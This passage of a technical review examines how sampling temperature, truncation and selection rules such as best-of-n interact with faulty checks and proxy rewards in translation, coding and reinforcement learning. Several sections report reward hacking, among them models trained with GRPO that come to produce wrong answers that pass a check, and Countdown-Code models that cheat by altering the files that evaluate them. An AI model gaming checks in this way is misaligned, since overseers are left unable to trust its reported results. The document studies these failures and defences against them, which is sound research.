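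Their remedy applies singular value decomposition to the table of similarities between candidates and pseudo-references. This splits the table into a sum of simpler patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. The method rebuilds the table from only the strongest one to three patterns and selects a candidate using the rebuilt table, on the theory that the weaker patterns are mostly noise in the metric.

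When BLEURT was the selector and only the strongest pattern was kept, BLEURT fell by 1.0 point, BLEU rose by 0.6 and COMET rose by 0.1. With BLEU as the selector, the method did not help. In one failure, it translated "duties or customs" into German as "Zölle oder Zölle" ("customs or customs"). The gains were small, and the researchers judged them only with automatic metrics.

### How far a small translation model can stand in for current models

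Freitag and colleagues' experiment shows that a wider sampler can raise scores on a learned metric while lowering human ratings, with the model and pool size unchanged. The effect can also occur with a large model, because it needs only a selector that overrates some translations and a sampler that produces those translations more often.

The size of the benefit from truncation is less likely to carry over. In the earlier German example, tokens below the 2% threshold held about a fifth of the probability. Khanbayov and Kurban's results with Qwen3-1.7B suggest that truncation usually removes much less in a recent model. A fixed threshold also suits translation better than open-ended writing.

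The kind of mistake may differ too. Freitag and colleagues trained their models on pairs of sentences and their translations, not on BLEURT scores, so the models could not learn habits that raise the score. Chat models are trained on human preferences and other rewards, which can make such habits common, and truncation does not remove common habits.

The later experiments do not fill these gaps. Kovacs and colleagues used human raters and a large language model, and Garcia Gilabert and colleagues used Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. But both groups drew candidates with epsilon sampling and did not compare it with other samplers.

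## Pass/fail checks and training on what passes

A translation metric ranks all the candidates in a pool, but for programs and mathematics problems a system can often accept or reject each response on its own, for example by running tests or comparing it with a known answer. The system then draws one response at a time and returns the first that passes. Developers also use these checks to choose responses for training, so a wrong response that passes can affect later models as well as one user.

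### Accepting the first response that passes

Suppose each draw has a probability c of being correct and passing the check, and a probability f of being wrong and passing it. The system stops at the first pass or gives up after K draws. It returns a wrong response on draw k if the first k − 1 draws fail the check and the next is a false positive, which has probability (1 − c − f)^(k−1) × f. Adding up all K draws gives:

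P(wrong response returned) = f/(c + f) × [1 − (1 − c − f)^K]

P(correct response returned) = c/(c + f) × [1 − (1 − c − f)^K]

A larger K raises both probabilities by the same factor, so the share of accepted responses that are wrong is f/(c + f) for any number of draws on one task. But under best-of-n, the winner can become more likely to be wrong as the pool grows.

The table shows the wrong share when f is 1%.

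| c | Something passes within 10 draws | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% | 3% |
| 10% | 69% | 9% |
| 1% | 18% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 91% |

With 1,000 draws, at least one candidate almost always passes in all four cases, but the share of passing candidates that are wrong stays the same. The same check is trustworthy on a task the model usually solves but nearly worthless on one it rarely solves.

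Checks also reject some correct responses, which lowers c. Brown and colleagues examined 122 programming problems from the CodeContests collection and found 35 whose tests reject solutions listed as correct. Some of these problems allow several right outputs, but the tests accept only one. If f were zero, such rejections would only increase the number of draws needed. With f at 1%, a check that rejects half of the correct responses lowers c from 10% to 5% and raises the share of passing responses that are wrong from 9% to 17%.

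### How decoding settings change the wrong share

Temperature and truncation change the wrong share only if they change the ratio of f to c. Suppose a check on the earlier prompt rejects the poor response but passes both the hack and the good response.

| Sampler | Hack | Good | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 50% | 30% | 62.5% |
| Squared and rescaled | 65.8% | 23.7% | 73.5% |
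| Two likeliest responses | 62.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Likeliest response only | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Removing the poor response made best-of-n worse, but with a pass/fail check it doesn't change the share of passing responses that are wrong, and it reduces the number of draws needed to get a pass. Sharpening raises that share here because the hack is more likely than the good response. If the good response were more likely, sharpening would lower the share.

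A higher temperature can have opposite effects on easy and hard tasks. In the earlier two-prompt example, the cool sampler was correct 95% of the time on the easy prompt and 0.1% of the time on the hard one. The warm sampler was correct 60% of the time on the easy prompt and 5% of the time on the hard one. Suppose the check passes all correct responses, and f is 1% with the cool sampler and 2% with the warm one.

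| Prompt | Wrong share, cool sampler | Wrong share, warm sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 3% |
| Hard | 91% | 29% |

The warm sampler produces twice as many false positives per draw, but on the hard prompt it produces 50 times as many correct responses.

Truncation lowers the share of accepted responses that are wrong if it removes a larger fraction of the false positives than of the correct responses. If it removes every correct response, everything the check accepts is wrong. With a perfect check, such as a proof checker for formal mathematics, f is zero under any setting, so only coverage matters.

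### False positives in short programs

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measures how often programs that pass a benchmark's tests are still wrong. HumanEval and MBPP have only a few tests per task, and their extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more. The paper uses the original tests as the check and counts a program as correct if it also passes the added tests. It samples at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, all at a temperature of 0.8.

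Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some weak models, passing programs were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no number of retries could match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. Poor tests on a subset of tasks caused most of the effect. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

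The researchers examined ten false positives and found mostly ordinary programming mistakes. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program did this but also converted each number to a whole number, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other programs mishandled an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. These are plausible mistakes, like the wrong price in the cleats problem, so truncation may well keep them, though the study did not measure the token probabilities.

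### Why later passes are less reliable

Stroebl and colleagues found that the wrong share rose with the number of attempts, although it is constant on any single task. It rises across a mixture of tasks because easy tasks pass early and the tasks that remain have a low c.

Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval shows the effect. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance that a program is correct, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The wrong share is therefore 4% on easy tasks and 63% on hard ones. Applying the formula draw by draw gives:

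| Draw on which a program first passes | Share of all tasks | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 67% | 16% |
| Second | 15% | 42% |
| Third | 7% | 58% |
| Fourth | 4% | 62% |

The value of another draw depends on how much harm a false positive does. If a correct program is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −4, accepting a program has positive expected value only when the chance that it is wrong is below 1 in 5. In the simplified model, the first draw meets that standard but the second does not.

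Stroebl and colleagues also computed the best limit on attempts from real programs. They shuffled the 200 samples for each task 1,000 times and recorded the average reward for each number of attempts. When a false positive did four times as much harm as a success did good, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. When the harm was large enough, the best choice was not to attempt the tasks at all. The calculation includes the harm from wrong programs but not the expense of computation.

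The best limit differs between models. The wrong share rose steeply with attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command families, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They also kept the temperature at 0.8 and did not test ways of making the samples more diverse, so the study does not show whether another sampler would raise or lower the wrong share.

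### Studies that varied the temperature

A few coding studies did change the temperature, but none of them separates c from f at each setting.

- *Bug reports.* *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023) tested LIBRO, which asks a model to write tests that reproduce a reported bug. Its precision, or the share of its selected outputs that were right, fell as the temperature rose. The selection algorithm still performed about equally well at every temperature, with the best overall results at 0.6.
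- *Program generation.* *CodeT* (2022) selected programs with tests that the model itself wrote. On HumanEval, a higher temperature improved both coverage with 100 programs and the accuracy of the selected program. The method worked well at 0.8.
- *Program repair.* *Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) tried temperatures from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5 produced the most patches that passed the tests at a temperature of 1, while GPT-4o-mini did best at a different setting.

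The repair study counts every patch that passes, which corresponds to c + f, so a temperature that raises this total might be producing more correct patches, more false positives or both. In another repair study, *Aligning the Objective of LLM-based Program Repair* (2024), 30 of the 210 patches that passed the tests (14%) were wrong when compared with the human fix. When at least five of ten samples for a bug passed, most of the passing patches were correct. This fits the formula, since a high pass rate usually means a high c.

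The CodeT results are more encouraging for higher temperatures, because the accuracy of the selected program depends on false positives as well as coverage. But CodeT also compares programs with one another, so its results may not carry over to a system that returns the first program that passes. Many wrong programs, including some of the false positives, just returned their input or a constant, which can be enough to pass a weak generated test.

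Changing the check can have a much larger effect on f. The developers of AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, generated extra tests by altering existing inputs and dropped problems with too few tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) estimates that this cut the false positive rate from 62% to 4%. Brown and colleagues later found that some correct solutions fail the tests in the resulting collection, CodeContests. They traced some of these failures to altered inputs that break the rules of the problem.

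Adding tests can only reduce f, but it can also reduce c. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) added generated tests to 257 problems. Fewer wrong programs passed on 120 of them, but fewer programs labeled correct passed on 134. Some of these losses corrected wrong labels. On one problem, the new tests removed 26 false positives and failed three programs that the old tests had passed as correct.

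### False positives in training data

Developers often train a model on its own responses that pass a check. They sample several responses to each problem, and training on the ones that pass makes similar responses more likely. If developers keep sampling on hard problems until a response passes, they collect more incorrect responses that pass the check from those problems.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured this on mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a passing and a failing response. Human experts and two language models then rechecked a random sample of the passing responses. The table gives the percentage that each judge considered wrong.

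| Judge | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The human experts judged almost half of the passing responses on the hardest group to be wrong. The language models found only a quarter to a half as many errors, so using one to filter the data would leave most false positives in. Rao and colleagues describe many of these responses as lucky guesses, which reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

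Their explanation uses the same arithmetic. Let α be the chance that a response is correct and ε the chance that a wrong one passes. Then c is α, f is (1 − α) × ε, and the wrong share is:

(1 − α)ε / [α + (1 − α)ε]

If the first pass comes only on attempt N, a simple estimate of the pass rate is 1/N, which implies a low α when N is large. With ε at 5%, the estimated share of passes that are wrong is 5% for N = 2, 16% for N = 4 and 79% for N = 16. The researchers also prove that the expected share rises with N if all values of α are equally likely beforehand. A late pass is evidence that the problem is hard for the model, but extra attempts do not themselves make a given problem's passes less reliable.

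The simple estimate correctly predicts that the wrong share rises with more attempts, but it overstates the rise. A wrong share of 28% after two attempts would imply an ε of about 22%, which would put the share at 56% after three attempts and 84% after four. The experts found 35%. One late pass is weak evidence about a problem's true pass rate, and ε probably differs between problems.

A second experiment tested a faulty check by replacing the correct answer with 0 on 20% of the problems. With 16 attempts per problem, the model produced a response that matched the false answer in 28.1% of cases, compared with 4.3% with two attempts. These percentages presumably count only the altered problems. A 4.3% chance over two attempts means about 2.2% per attempt, which would give 30% over 16 if the attempts were independent, so repeated guessing accounts for nearly all of the increase.

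More contaminated training data did not always produce a worse model. With the altered answers, accuracy fell from 20.0% after the first round to 12.7% after the fourth when training used two attempts per problem, but ended at 19.1% when it used 16. Sampling 16 attempts also produced about four times as many training examples. With unaltered answers, final accuracy with 16 attempts was slightly lower than with two for Llama-3.1-8B (20.7% against 21.7%) and slightly higher for Qwen3-4B (57.8% against 56.7%).

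Rao and colleagues prefer to stop after two attempts. If both fail, the model sees its failed solution and the right answer and writes a correction. The system keeps the correction only if its reasoning leads to the answer without relying on having been given it. With the altered answers, this method reached 20.4%. All attempts used a temperature of 1, so the experiments show the effect of more attempts but not of temperature.

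### A hack must appear before a model can learn it

Reinforcement learning repeats this selection throughout training. GRPO, for example, works roughly as follows:

1. The model draws a group of responses to a problem, for example eight.
2. A check gives each response a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The result is the response's advantage.
4. An update makes the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more likely, and those of responses with a negative advantage less likely.

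If a hack passes and the other seven responses fail, the hack has an advantage of 7/8 and each of the others has −1/8. If the hack never appears and all eight responses fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A hack therefore has to be sampled before training can reinforce it directly. A hack with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per response has a 3% chance of appearing in 320 responses, but is almost certain to appear in 100,000.

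Once a model starts producing a hack, it can learn the hack quickly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applied GRPO, with only 320 responses per run, to two models that had first learned from different mixtures of examples and already produced many hacks.

| | First model, before | First model, after | Second model, before | Second model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the check | 69.5% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 98.8% |
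| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% | 31.2% | 0.5% |
| Wrong share of accepted responses | 56.2% | 97.8% | 61.2% | 99.5% |

Training reinforced whatever passed the check, so c fell and f rose even though the check stayed the same. Truncation would probably not have prevented this, since hacks were common from the start.

Where a hack is rare at first, decoding settings could matter more. A truncation rule could stop the model from ever drawing a hack that depends on an unlikely token, and a higher temperature could make such a hack appear sooner. These are inferences from how the training works, and they apply equally to rare correct solutions, which are why developers want varied samples. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026), for example, tried temperatures from 0.1 to 2.5 and counted how many training problems a model solved at least once in four attempts, but did not measure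 hacking.

Other researchers build the search for variety into training. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) trains a small policy that chooses the temperature for every token, using the same reward as the model. If the check has false positives, a policy trained this way would also learn temperatures that lead to them. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) adds a reward for diversity, which the model could hack because producing different responses is easier than solving a hard problem. The method therefore caps this reward and gives it only to responses that the check accepts.

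*Countdown-Code* (2026) measured reward hacking at two temperatures. Models in its test environment can cheat by changing the files that evaluate their work. Qwen2.5-3B learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, while Qwen2.5-7B did so only after fine-tuning on examples that included cheating. After training, the larger model cheated 96.3% of the time with greedy decoding and 85.0% at a temperature of 1. The smaller model's rate hardly changed with temperature.

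Lower temperature thus made the larger model cheat more often, as expected from the earlier example in which the hack is the most likely response. This result concerns the temperature used after training, so it does not show whether sampling at a lower temperature during training would have kept the model from learning to cheat.

Developers can also change the reward. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment with human-style demonstrations, 10% of which contained cheating. A second network learned to distinguish the model's responses from the demonstrations, and its judgment became part of the reward. Cheating stayed minimal, and accuracy came close to that of a model trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that once cheating is far more common in the model's responses than in the demonstrations, the network recognises it as a sign of a generated response.

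### When the learner ignores truncation

Truncation during training causes a separate problem. Usually one program generates the responses and another, the learner, updates the model. If the first samples with top-k or top-p but the learner uses the full softmax probabilities, their distributions differ. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, call this sampler mismatch and show how it can distort a model's probabilities.

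Adding the same constant to every advantage normally makes no difference on average. A positive constant raises the logit of each sampled token and lowers the others, and these changes cancel out when the samples follow the learner's probabilities. They don't cancel out under truncation, because the average change in a token's logit is proportional to its probability under the sampler minus its probability under the learner. The customer-service example shows this with top-k at k = 2 and a positive constant.

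| Token | Learner's probability | Sampler's probability | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 0.637 | 0.759 | +0.122 |
| escalate the case | 0.202 | 0.241 | +0.039 |
| ask for clarification | 0.142 | 0 | −0.142 |
| deny the request | 0.019 | 0 | −0.019 |

A positive constant makes the kept tokens more likely and the removed ones less likely, so entropy falls. A negative constant does the reverse and raises entropy, even though the removed tokens were never sampled. Wang and colleagues prove that entropy moves in these directions under top-k, top-p, min-p and temperatures below 1. The directions reverse for temperatures above 1 without truncation, if the learner does not apply the same temperature.

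The constant can arise even though the advantages in a group sum to zero, because longer responses contribute more tokens. Suppose a correct response of 100 tokens has an advantage of +0.5 and a wrong one of 300 tokens has −0.5. The average advantage over all 400 tokens is −0.25. Since wrong responses tend to be longer, the average is often negative and entropy rises.

The average depends heavily on how developers treat responses that reach the length limit. It is more negative when they count these responses as failures, and positive when they leave them out of the update but still include them in the group's average reward. Wang and colleagues compared the two practices on Qwen3.5-2B, sampling with k = 20 and then p = 0.95. The table gives the change in entropy per training step, in thousandths of a nat.

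| Sampler and learner | Over-length responses left out | Over-length responses counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated sampler, ordinary learner | −9.4 | +11.9 |
| Truncated sampler, matching learner | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| No truncation | −0.4 | −1.1 |

With the ordinary learner, the treatment of long responses determined whether the model's outputs became more or less varied. This effect nearly disappeared without truncation or with a matching learner, so the problem comes from the mismatch between truncated sampling and the ordinary learner rather than from truncation itself.

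When over-length responses counted as failures, the mismatch cut accuracy on unseen problems from 45.8% to 28.1% after 25 steps and to zero after 50. With a matching learner, accuracy reached 69.2% after 100 steps. A 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 75.3% in ten steps with the mismatch and rose to 84.2% without it. Part of that rise may be recovery, since the model had already trained for 20 steps with the mismatch.

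To fix this, the sampling program records which tokens it kept at each step, and the learner applies the same mask by rescaling its own probabilities over those tokens. In these experiments, the learner instead recomputed the kept tokens using the same rule, and the result differed for only 0.06% of sampled tokens. For temperature, the learner divides its logits by the same T used in sampling.

A more familiar correction, the importance ratio, hardly helps with truncation. It multiplies each update by the learner's probability for the token divided by the sampler's. For every kept token, that ratio equals the combined probability of all the kept tokens, which averaged 0.99 here. The correction therefore shrank updates by about 1% on average, and 98% of the difference between the two practices remained. No ratio can restore the tokens that truncation removes, because they never appear in the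 samples. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) switched off top-p in their training runs for *Stale but Stable* because their analysis requires the sampler to be able to produce every token the learner might.

Even with truncation off, the two programs do not agree exactly. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters, because their numerical precision and order of calculations differ. Importance ratios do address this kind of mismatch, though Yu, Zhao and colleagues cap them to stop rare large values from destabilising training.

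These mismatch studies recorded only entropy and accuracy on mathematics problems, and none measured reward hacking. A mismatch that raises entropy could make a model sample rare hacks more often, and one that lowers entropy could reinforce a hack it already produces often. Replaying the mask corrects the update but does not make the check more accurate, so a false positive made of permitted tokens still earns a full reward.

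### Sampling settings in published training recipes

Wang and colleagues also surveyed how developers sample during this kind of training. They collected 123 technical reports, papers and public recipes, then set aside 18 that they had sought out because the software involved truncates by default. The remaining 105 divide as follows.

| Sampling during training | Number |
|---|---|
| No truncation, learner uses the same temperature | 46 |
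| Truncation, matching learner | 2 |
| Truncation, no correction | 5 |
| Temperature that the learner does not apply | 2 |
| Not disclosed | 50 |

Among the 55 recipes that disclose their settings, 46 avoid truncation and seven train with an uncorrected mismatch. Plain sampling is also the default in most of the training software examined. One exception is ROLL, which samples at temperature 0.95 with top-p 0.7 and top-k 50, and its learner corrects for none of these. torchtitan does not run with top-p below 1.

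The settings developers recommend for using an open model, such as p = 0.95 and k = 20, are not evidence of how they trained it. Most technical reports on large models do not disclose their training settings, so the survey describes public recipes better than the leading companies' practice.

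## Choosing decoding settings and selection rule together

Decoding settings and selection rules can partly replace each other. Lowering the temperature favours likely responses before selection, and a selector can do much the same afterwards by adding a likelihood bonus to each response's score. Selectors can also use the proxy reward more cautiously, which no decoding setting can do.

### Sharpening as a bonus for likely responses

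Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, study a distribution that combines the model's probability p(y) for a response with its proxy reward r(y):

P(y) is proportional to p(y)^a × exp(b × r(y))

The exponent a sharpens the model's probabilities when it is above 1 and flattens them when it is below 1. The number b sets how strongly the proxy counts. Since p^a equals p × exp((a − 1) × log p), the same distribution can be written as:

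P(y) is proportional to p(y) × exp[b × r(y) + (a − 1) × log p(y)]

Sharpening the model is the same as leaving it unsharpened and adding a term to the reward that is higher for likelier responses.

Suppose a model can give three responses and b is 2. The last two columns show how often each response is chosen.

| Response | p | b × r | log p | Adjusted reward, a = 2 | Share, a = 1 | Share, a = 2 |
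|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.60 | 1.4 | −0.51 | 0.89 | 58.2% | 85.7% |
| Poor | 0.35 | 0.4 | −1.05 | −0.65 | 12.5% | 10.7% |
| Hack | 0.05 | 3.2 | −3.00 | 0.20 | 29.3% | 3.6% |

The proxy scores the hack highest, but the likelihood bonus puts the good response first. Sharpening helps here because the hack is rare, but as an earlier example showed, it makes common hacks worse.

### Why token temperature only approximates this

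If every response is a single token, sampling at temperature 1/a gives each response a probability exactly proportional to p(y)^a. In longer responses, temperature rescales the probabilities at every step, so a response has probability p(y)^a divided by Z₁ × Z₂ × …, where Zₜ is the sum of all the token probabilities at step t, each raised to the power a. When a > 1, Zₜ is smaller at steps where the probabilities are spread out, so temperature favors responses that pass through uncertain steps more than p(y)^a alone would.

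In the earlier example with first tokens A and B, this second bonus is why B got 31% instead of 82% at T = 0.5.

Truncation fits the same description. It gives an infinite penalty to any response that contains a removed token, and gives the remaining responses a small bonus at each step where it removes tokens. None of these adjustments depends on the proxy reward.

As with the power distribution, sampling exactly from the combined distribution is impractical for long responses. Wang and colleagues instead draw complete responses from the unsharpened model and choose among them using the adjusted reward. This method can only reweight responses already in the pool, and it requires log-probabilities. A developer who has already lowered the temperature would also be sharpening the distribution twice.

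### How far to trust the model and the proxy

Wang and colleagues tested the formula on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. The answers are single letters, so the researchers could sample exactly from the combined distribution. They built an artificial proxy that rewards a wrong answer at a rate they could set, and used 200 questions with known answers to find the best a and b. They then measured accuracy on the other 4,041 questions.

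Without the proxy, the model LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 63.4% of questions correctly by sampling and 66.1% by greedy decoding. Following the proxy alone gives exactly the proxy's accuracy. The combination generally did better than either, and the best settings changed with the quality of the proxy:

- With a very accurate proxy, the best a was close to 0, which means ignoring the model's own preferences.
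- With a mediocre proxy, the best a was larger, so the model's confidence counted for more.
- Below about 40% accuracy, roughly the level of random guessing on this test, the best b was negative. The proxy then pointed to wrong answers often enough to serve as evidence against whatever it favoured.

If b could not go below zero, accuracy fell back to about its level without the proxy. Results were similar for two other models.

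The best amount of sharpening therefore depends on the proxy reward model, so a temperature that suits one may not suit another. Setting a = 0 treats every possible answer as equally plausible. That setting does not carry over from questions with at most five possible answers to long responses, where it would treat gibberish as being as plausible as sensible text.

### Four models scoring the same answers

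The formula can also combine several scorers, each with its own weight. In a second experiment, one of four small language models wrote up to 200 answers to each GSM8K problem, and all four scored them by average log-probability per token. Wang and colleagues fitted the weights on 200 problems and tested them on 1,119 others. The table gives accuracy averaged over pools of 20 to 200 answers. "Best single rule" is the most accurate version of best-of-n, using either one model's score or the unweighted sum of all four scores.

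| Model writing the answers | One random answer | Equal weights | Best single rule | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 55.5% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 56.0% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 71.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Fitting the weights added 5 to 10 points over equal weights for the three weaker models. When Gemma or Qwen2 generated the answers, most of the positive weight went to Phi-3.5, the strongest of the four, so much of the gain in those cases came from a stronger model evaluating a weaker model's answers. A single answer from Phi-3.5 was still more accurate than any selection from the other models' pools.

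The weight on the writer's own score corresponds to a, although it applies to average rather than total log-probability. Wang and colleagues report weights of −0.04 for Gemma, −2.36 for Qwen2, 17.0 for Qwen3 and 8.82 for Phi-3.5. It was thus worth ignoring or reversing the probabilities from the two weakest writers, Gemma and Qwen2, and sharpening those from Qwen3 and Phi-3.5.

Adding scorers helps less when they make the same mistakes, as the translation experiments with several metrics also suggested. In Wang and colleagues' simplified model with two possible answers, if one scorer is right 84% of the time, four such scorers with independent errors are together right 98% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, four are right 90% of the time, and adding more can't raise accuracy above 92%.

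The fitting depends on problems with known answers, because without them nobody could tell that Phi-3.5 should get a weight of 34 on Gemma's answers or that a proxy should get a negative weight.

### Soft best-of-n

Other methods leave the sampler unchanged and make selection less extreme. The methods below need only the responses and their scores, plus data for choosing a setting, so they also work with commercial models whose temperature is fixed.

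*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) replaces the final choice with a weighted draw:

1. Draw n responses and compute their proxy rewards.
2. Give each response the weight exp(b × r).
3. Choose one response at random in proportion to the weights.

The method applies a softmax to the scores of complete responses, so b controls how much a difference in proxy reward affects which response is selected. At b = 0, it returns an ordinary sample, and as b grows, it approaches best-of-n. Token temperature and top-k do not use the proxy reward.

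With enough candidates, the result approaches the combined distribution above with a = 1. The paper illustrates the benefit with three possible responses, which have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and proxy rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-10 gives an average proxy reward of 0.42, and setting b to about 3.7 in the combined distribution gives the same average.

| | Best-of-10 | Combined distribution |
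|---|---|---|
| Common response | 6% | 36% |
| Middle response | 54% | 17% |
| Rare response | 40% | 47% |
| KL from the model | 1.23 nats | 0.76 nats |

Best-of-10 uses only the order of the scores, so it moves a lot of probability from the common response to the middle one for a small gain in reward. The combined distribution reaches the same reward while changing the model's output less. It also gives the rare response more probability, so it would do more harm if that response were a hack.

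The main theorem limits how far soft best-of-n can be from the combined distribution. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence is at most:

sinh²(b/2) / n

With 100 candidates, this limit is 0.014 nats for b = 2 and 0.37 nats for b = 5, but 55 nats for b = 10, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. Stronger selection needs much larger pools to work as intended.

Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n as a defence against reward hacking. In an experiment with 60,000 summaries, they reversed the proxy's ranking among the top responses. When they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best value of b gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once pools reached about 50 responses. With trained proxies, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen b reached the peak true reward and avoided the decline that followed.

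### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and b. Khalaf and colleagues propose a method with only one, which they call Best-of-Poisson:

1. Draw a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and add 1.
2. Draw that many responses.
3. Return the one with the highest proxy reward.

The average pool has μ + 1 candidates, and μ can be any positive number, so selection strength can change smoothly rather than in whole steps. With μ = 1.5, for example, 22% of prompts get a single response, so there is no selection for them.

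Mixing pool sizes in this way closely approximates the combined distribution with a = 1. If the proxy rewards are evenly spread, as they are after conversion to ranks, the two distributions' KL divergences from the model differ by at most 0.007 nats when their average proxy rewards are equal. A developer can therefore get nearly the best trade-off between proxy reward and KL without generating a large pool for every prompt.

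This does not make the proxy more reliable. In the experiments, true reward under Best-of-Poisson rose and then fell as μ increased, just as it did under best-of-n.

### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, also from Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the selection strength at which true reward peaks. It works with best-of-n, soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson:

1. Collect responses with both proxy and true rewards.
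2. Convert the proxy rewards to ranks between 0 and 1.
3. For a given strength, work out how often the method would choose each rank, and from that the expected true reward.
4. Find the strength at which a small increase no longer changes the expected true reward.

At the peak in step 4, proxy rank and true reward are uncorrelated among the responses that soft best-of-n returns, so favouring higher ranks more strongly brings no gain.

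A simple case shows how step 4 works for best-of-n. Suppose true reward equals proxy rank, except that the top 5% of responses are worthless. Best-of-n then has an expected true reward of:

n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n+1)

This is 0.45 for n = 1, peaks at 0.62 for n = 4 and falls to 0.32 for n = 20. If only the top 1% were worthless, the peak would be at about n = 10.

The method relies on the curve having a single peak, but the earlier counterexample to Khalaf and colleagues' theorem shows that it may not. Computing true reward at many strengths and choosing the strength with the highest value avoids this problem. The chosen strength also applies only to the sampler that produced the responses, because changing temperature or truncation changes how good the responses at each rank are and can move the peak.

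Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger reward model that needs more compute, or a language-model judge, could supply the true rewards for this one-time calibration. HedgeTune would then find the peak of that model's scores, and any mistakes the model shares with the proxy would carry over into the result.

### Favouring responses that resemble the pool

A selector can also penalise unusual responses. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) scores each candidate by its proxy reward plus β times its average similarity to the pool. A separate language model measures similarity in meaning. Setting β to 0 gives best-of-n, and a very large β gives minimum Bayes risk decoding, the method used in the translation experiments.

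The method thus controls how unusual a response's meaning can be. Top-k cannot, because it only ranks individual tokens, and a response made of likely tokens can still differ in meaning from every other candidate.

Jinnai and colleagues also tried adding a bonus for log-probability, which corresponds to sharpening in Wang and colleagues' formula. In most cases it did not improve on best-of-n. Log-probability does not account for the similarity between texts such as "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it", and it varies widely. For one question about Broadway actors, the penalties for 128 responses ranged from 627 to 5,870 before being multiplied by the penalty strength.

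In the main experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model generated up to 128 responses per prompt at T = 1 with top-p at 0.9. A stronger reward model, Eurus, stood in for true reward. The similarity bonus lowered proxy reward but raised the Eurus score in most settings. About ten prompts scored by Eurus were enough to find a nearly optimal strength for the bonus.

*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) compared several such rules with the same model and sampler. The table shows how often each rule beat best-of-n on prompts that test harmlessness, according to Eurus, with ties counted as half a win. The number after each proxy is its rank correlation with Eurus.

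| Selection rule | SHP-Large (0.09) | OpenAssistant (0.37) | RM-Mistral-7B (0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random response | 52.7% | 26.7% | 7.1% |
| Similarity alone | 57.4% | 40.8% | 14.8% |
| Proxy and similarity | 62.2% | 52.1% | 49.9% |
| Proxy and log-probability | 46.9% | 48.2% | 47.4% |
| Proxy, with a penalty for short responses | 54.8% | 52.2% | 51.6% |

With the weakest proxy, best-of-n did slightly worse than a random response, so removing unlikely tokens with top-p did not make that proxy safe to maximise. Adding the similarity bonus turned this loss into a clear gain, but it made no difference with the best proxy.

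The log-probability rule did worse than best-of-n with all three proxies. On general instructions with SHP-Large, it won 26.4% of comparisons. The best bonus strength was always 0.0001, the smallest value tried, so an even weaker bonus might have worked better. Ichihara and colleagues found that the model gives shorter responses higher probabilities, so the rule favours them, as exact power sampling did.

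Penalising short responses instead was the most consistent rule, with a win rate of at least 49.9% in all 15 combinations of proxy and prompt set. Human raters need to confirm this result, because a judge that favours longer answers would produce the same pattern. The best strength for the similarity bonus ranged from 0.0001 to 20, so a value tuned for one proxy can't be relied on for another.

### Separating pool size from caution

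In best-of-n, the pool size n determines both how likely the pool is to contain a good response and how strongly selection favours the proxy's errors. InferenceTimePessimism, the cautious rule that Huang and colleagues proposed alongside their bound, uses a second number, β, to set the degree of caution:

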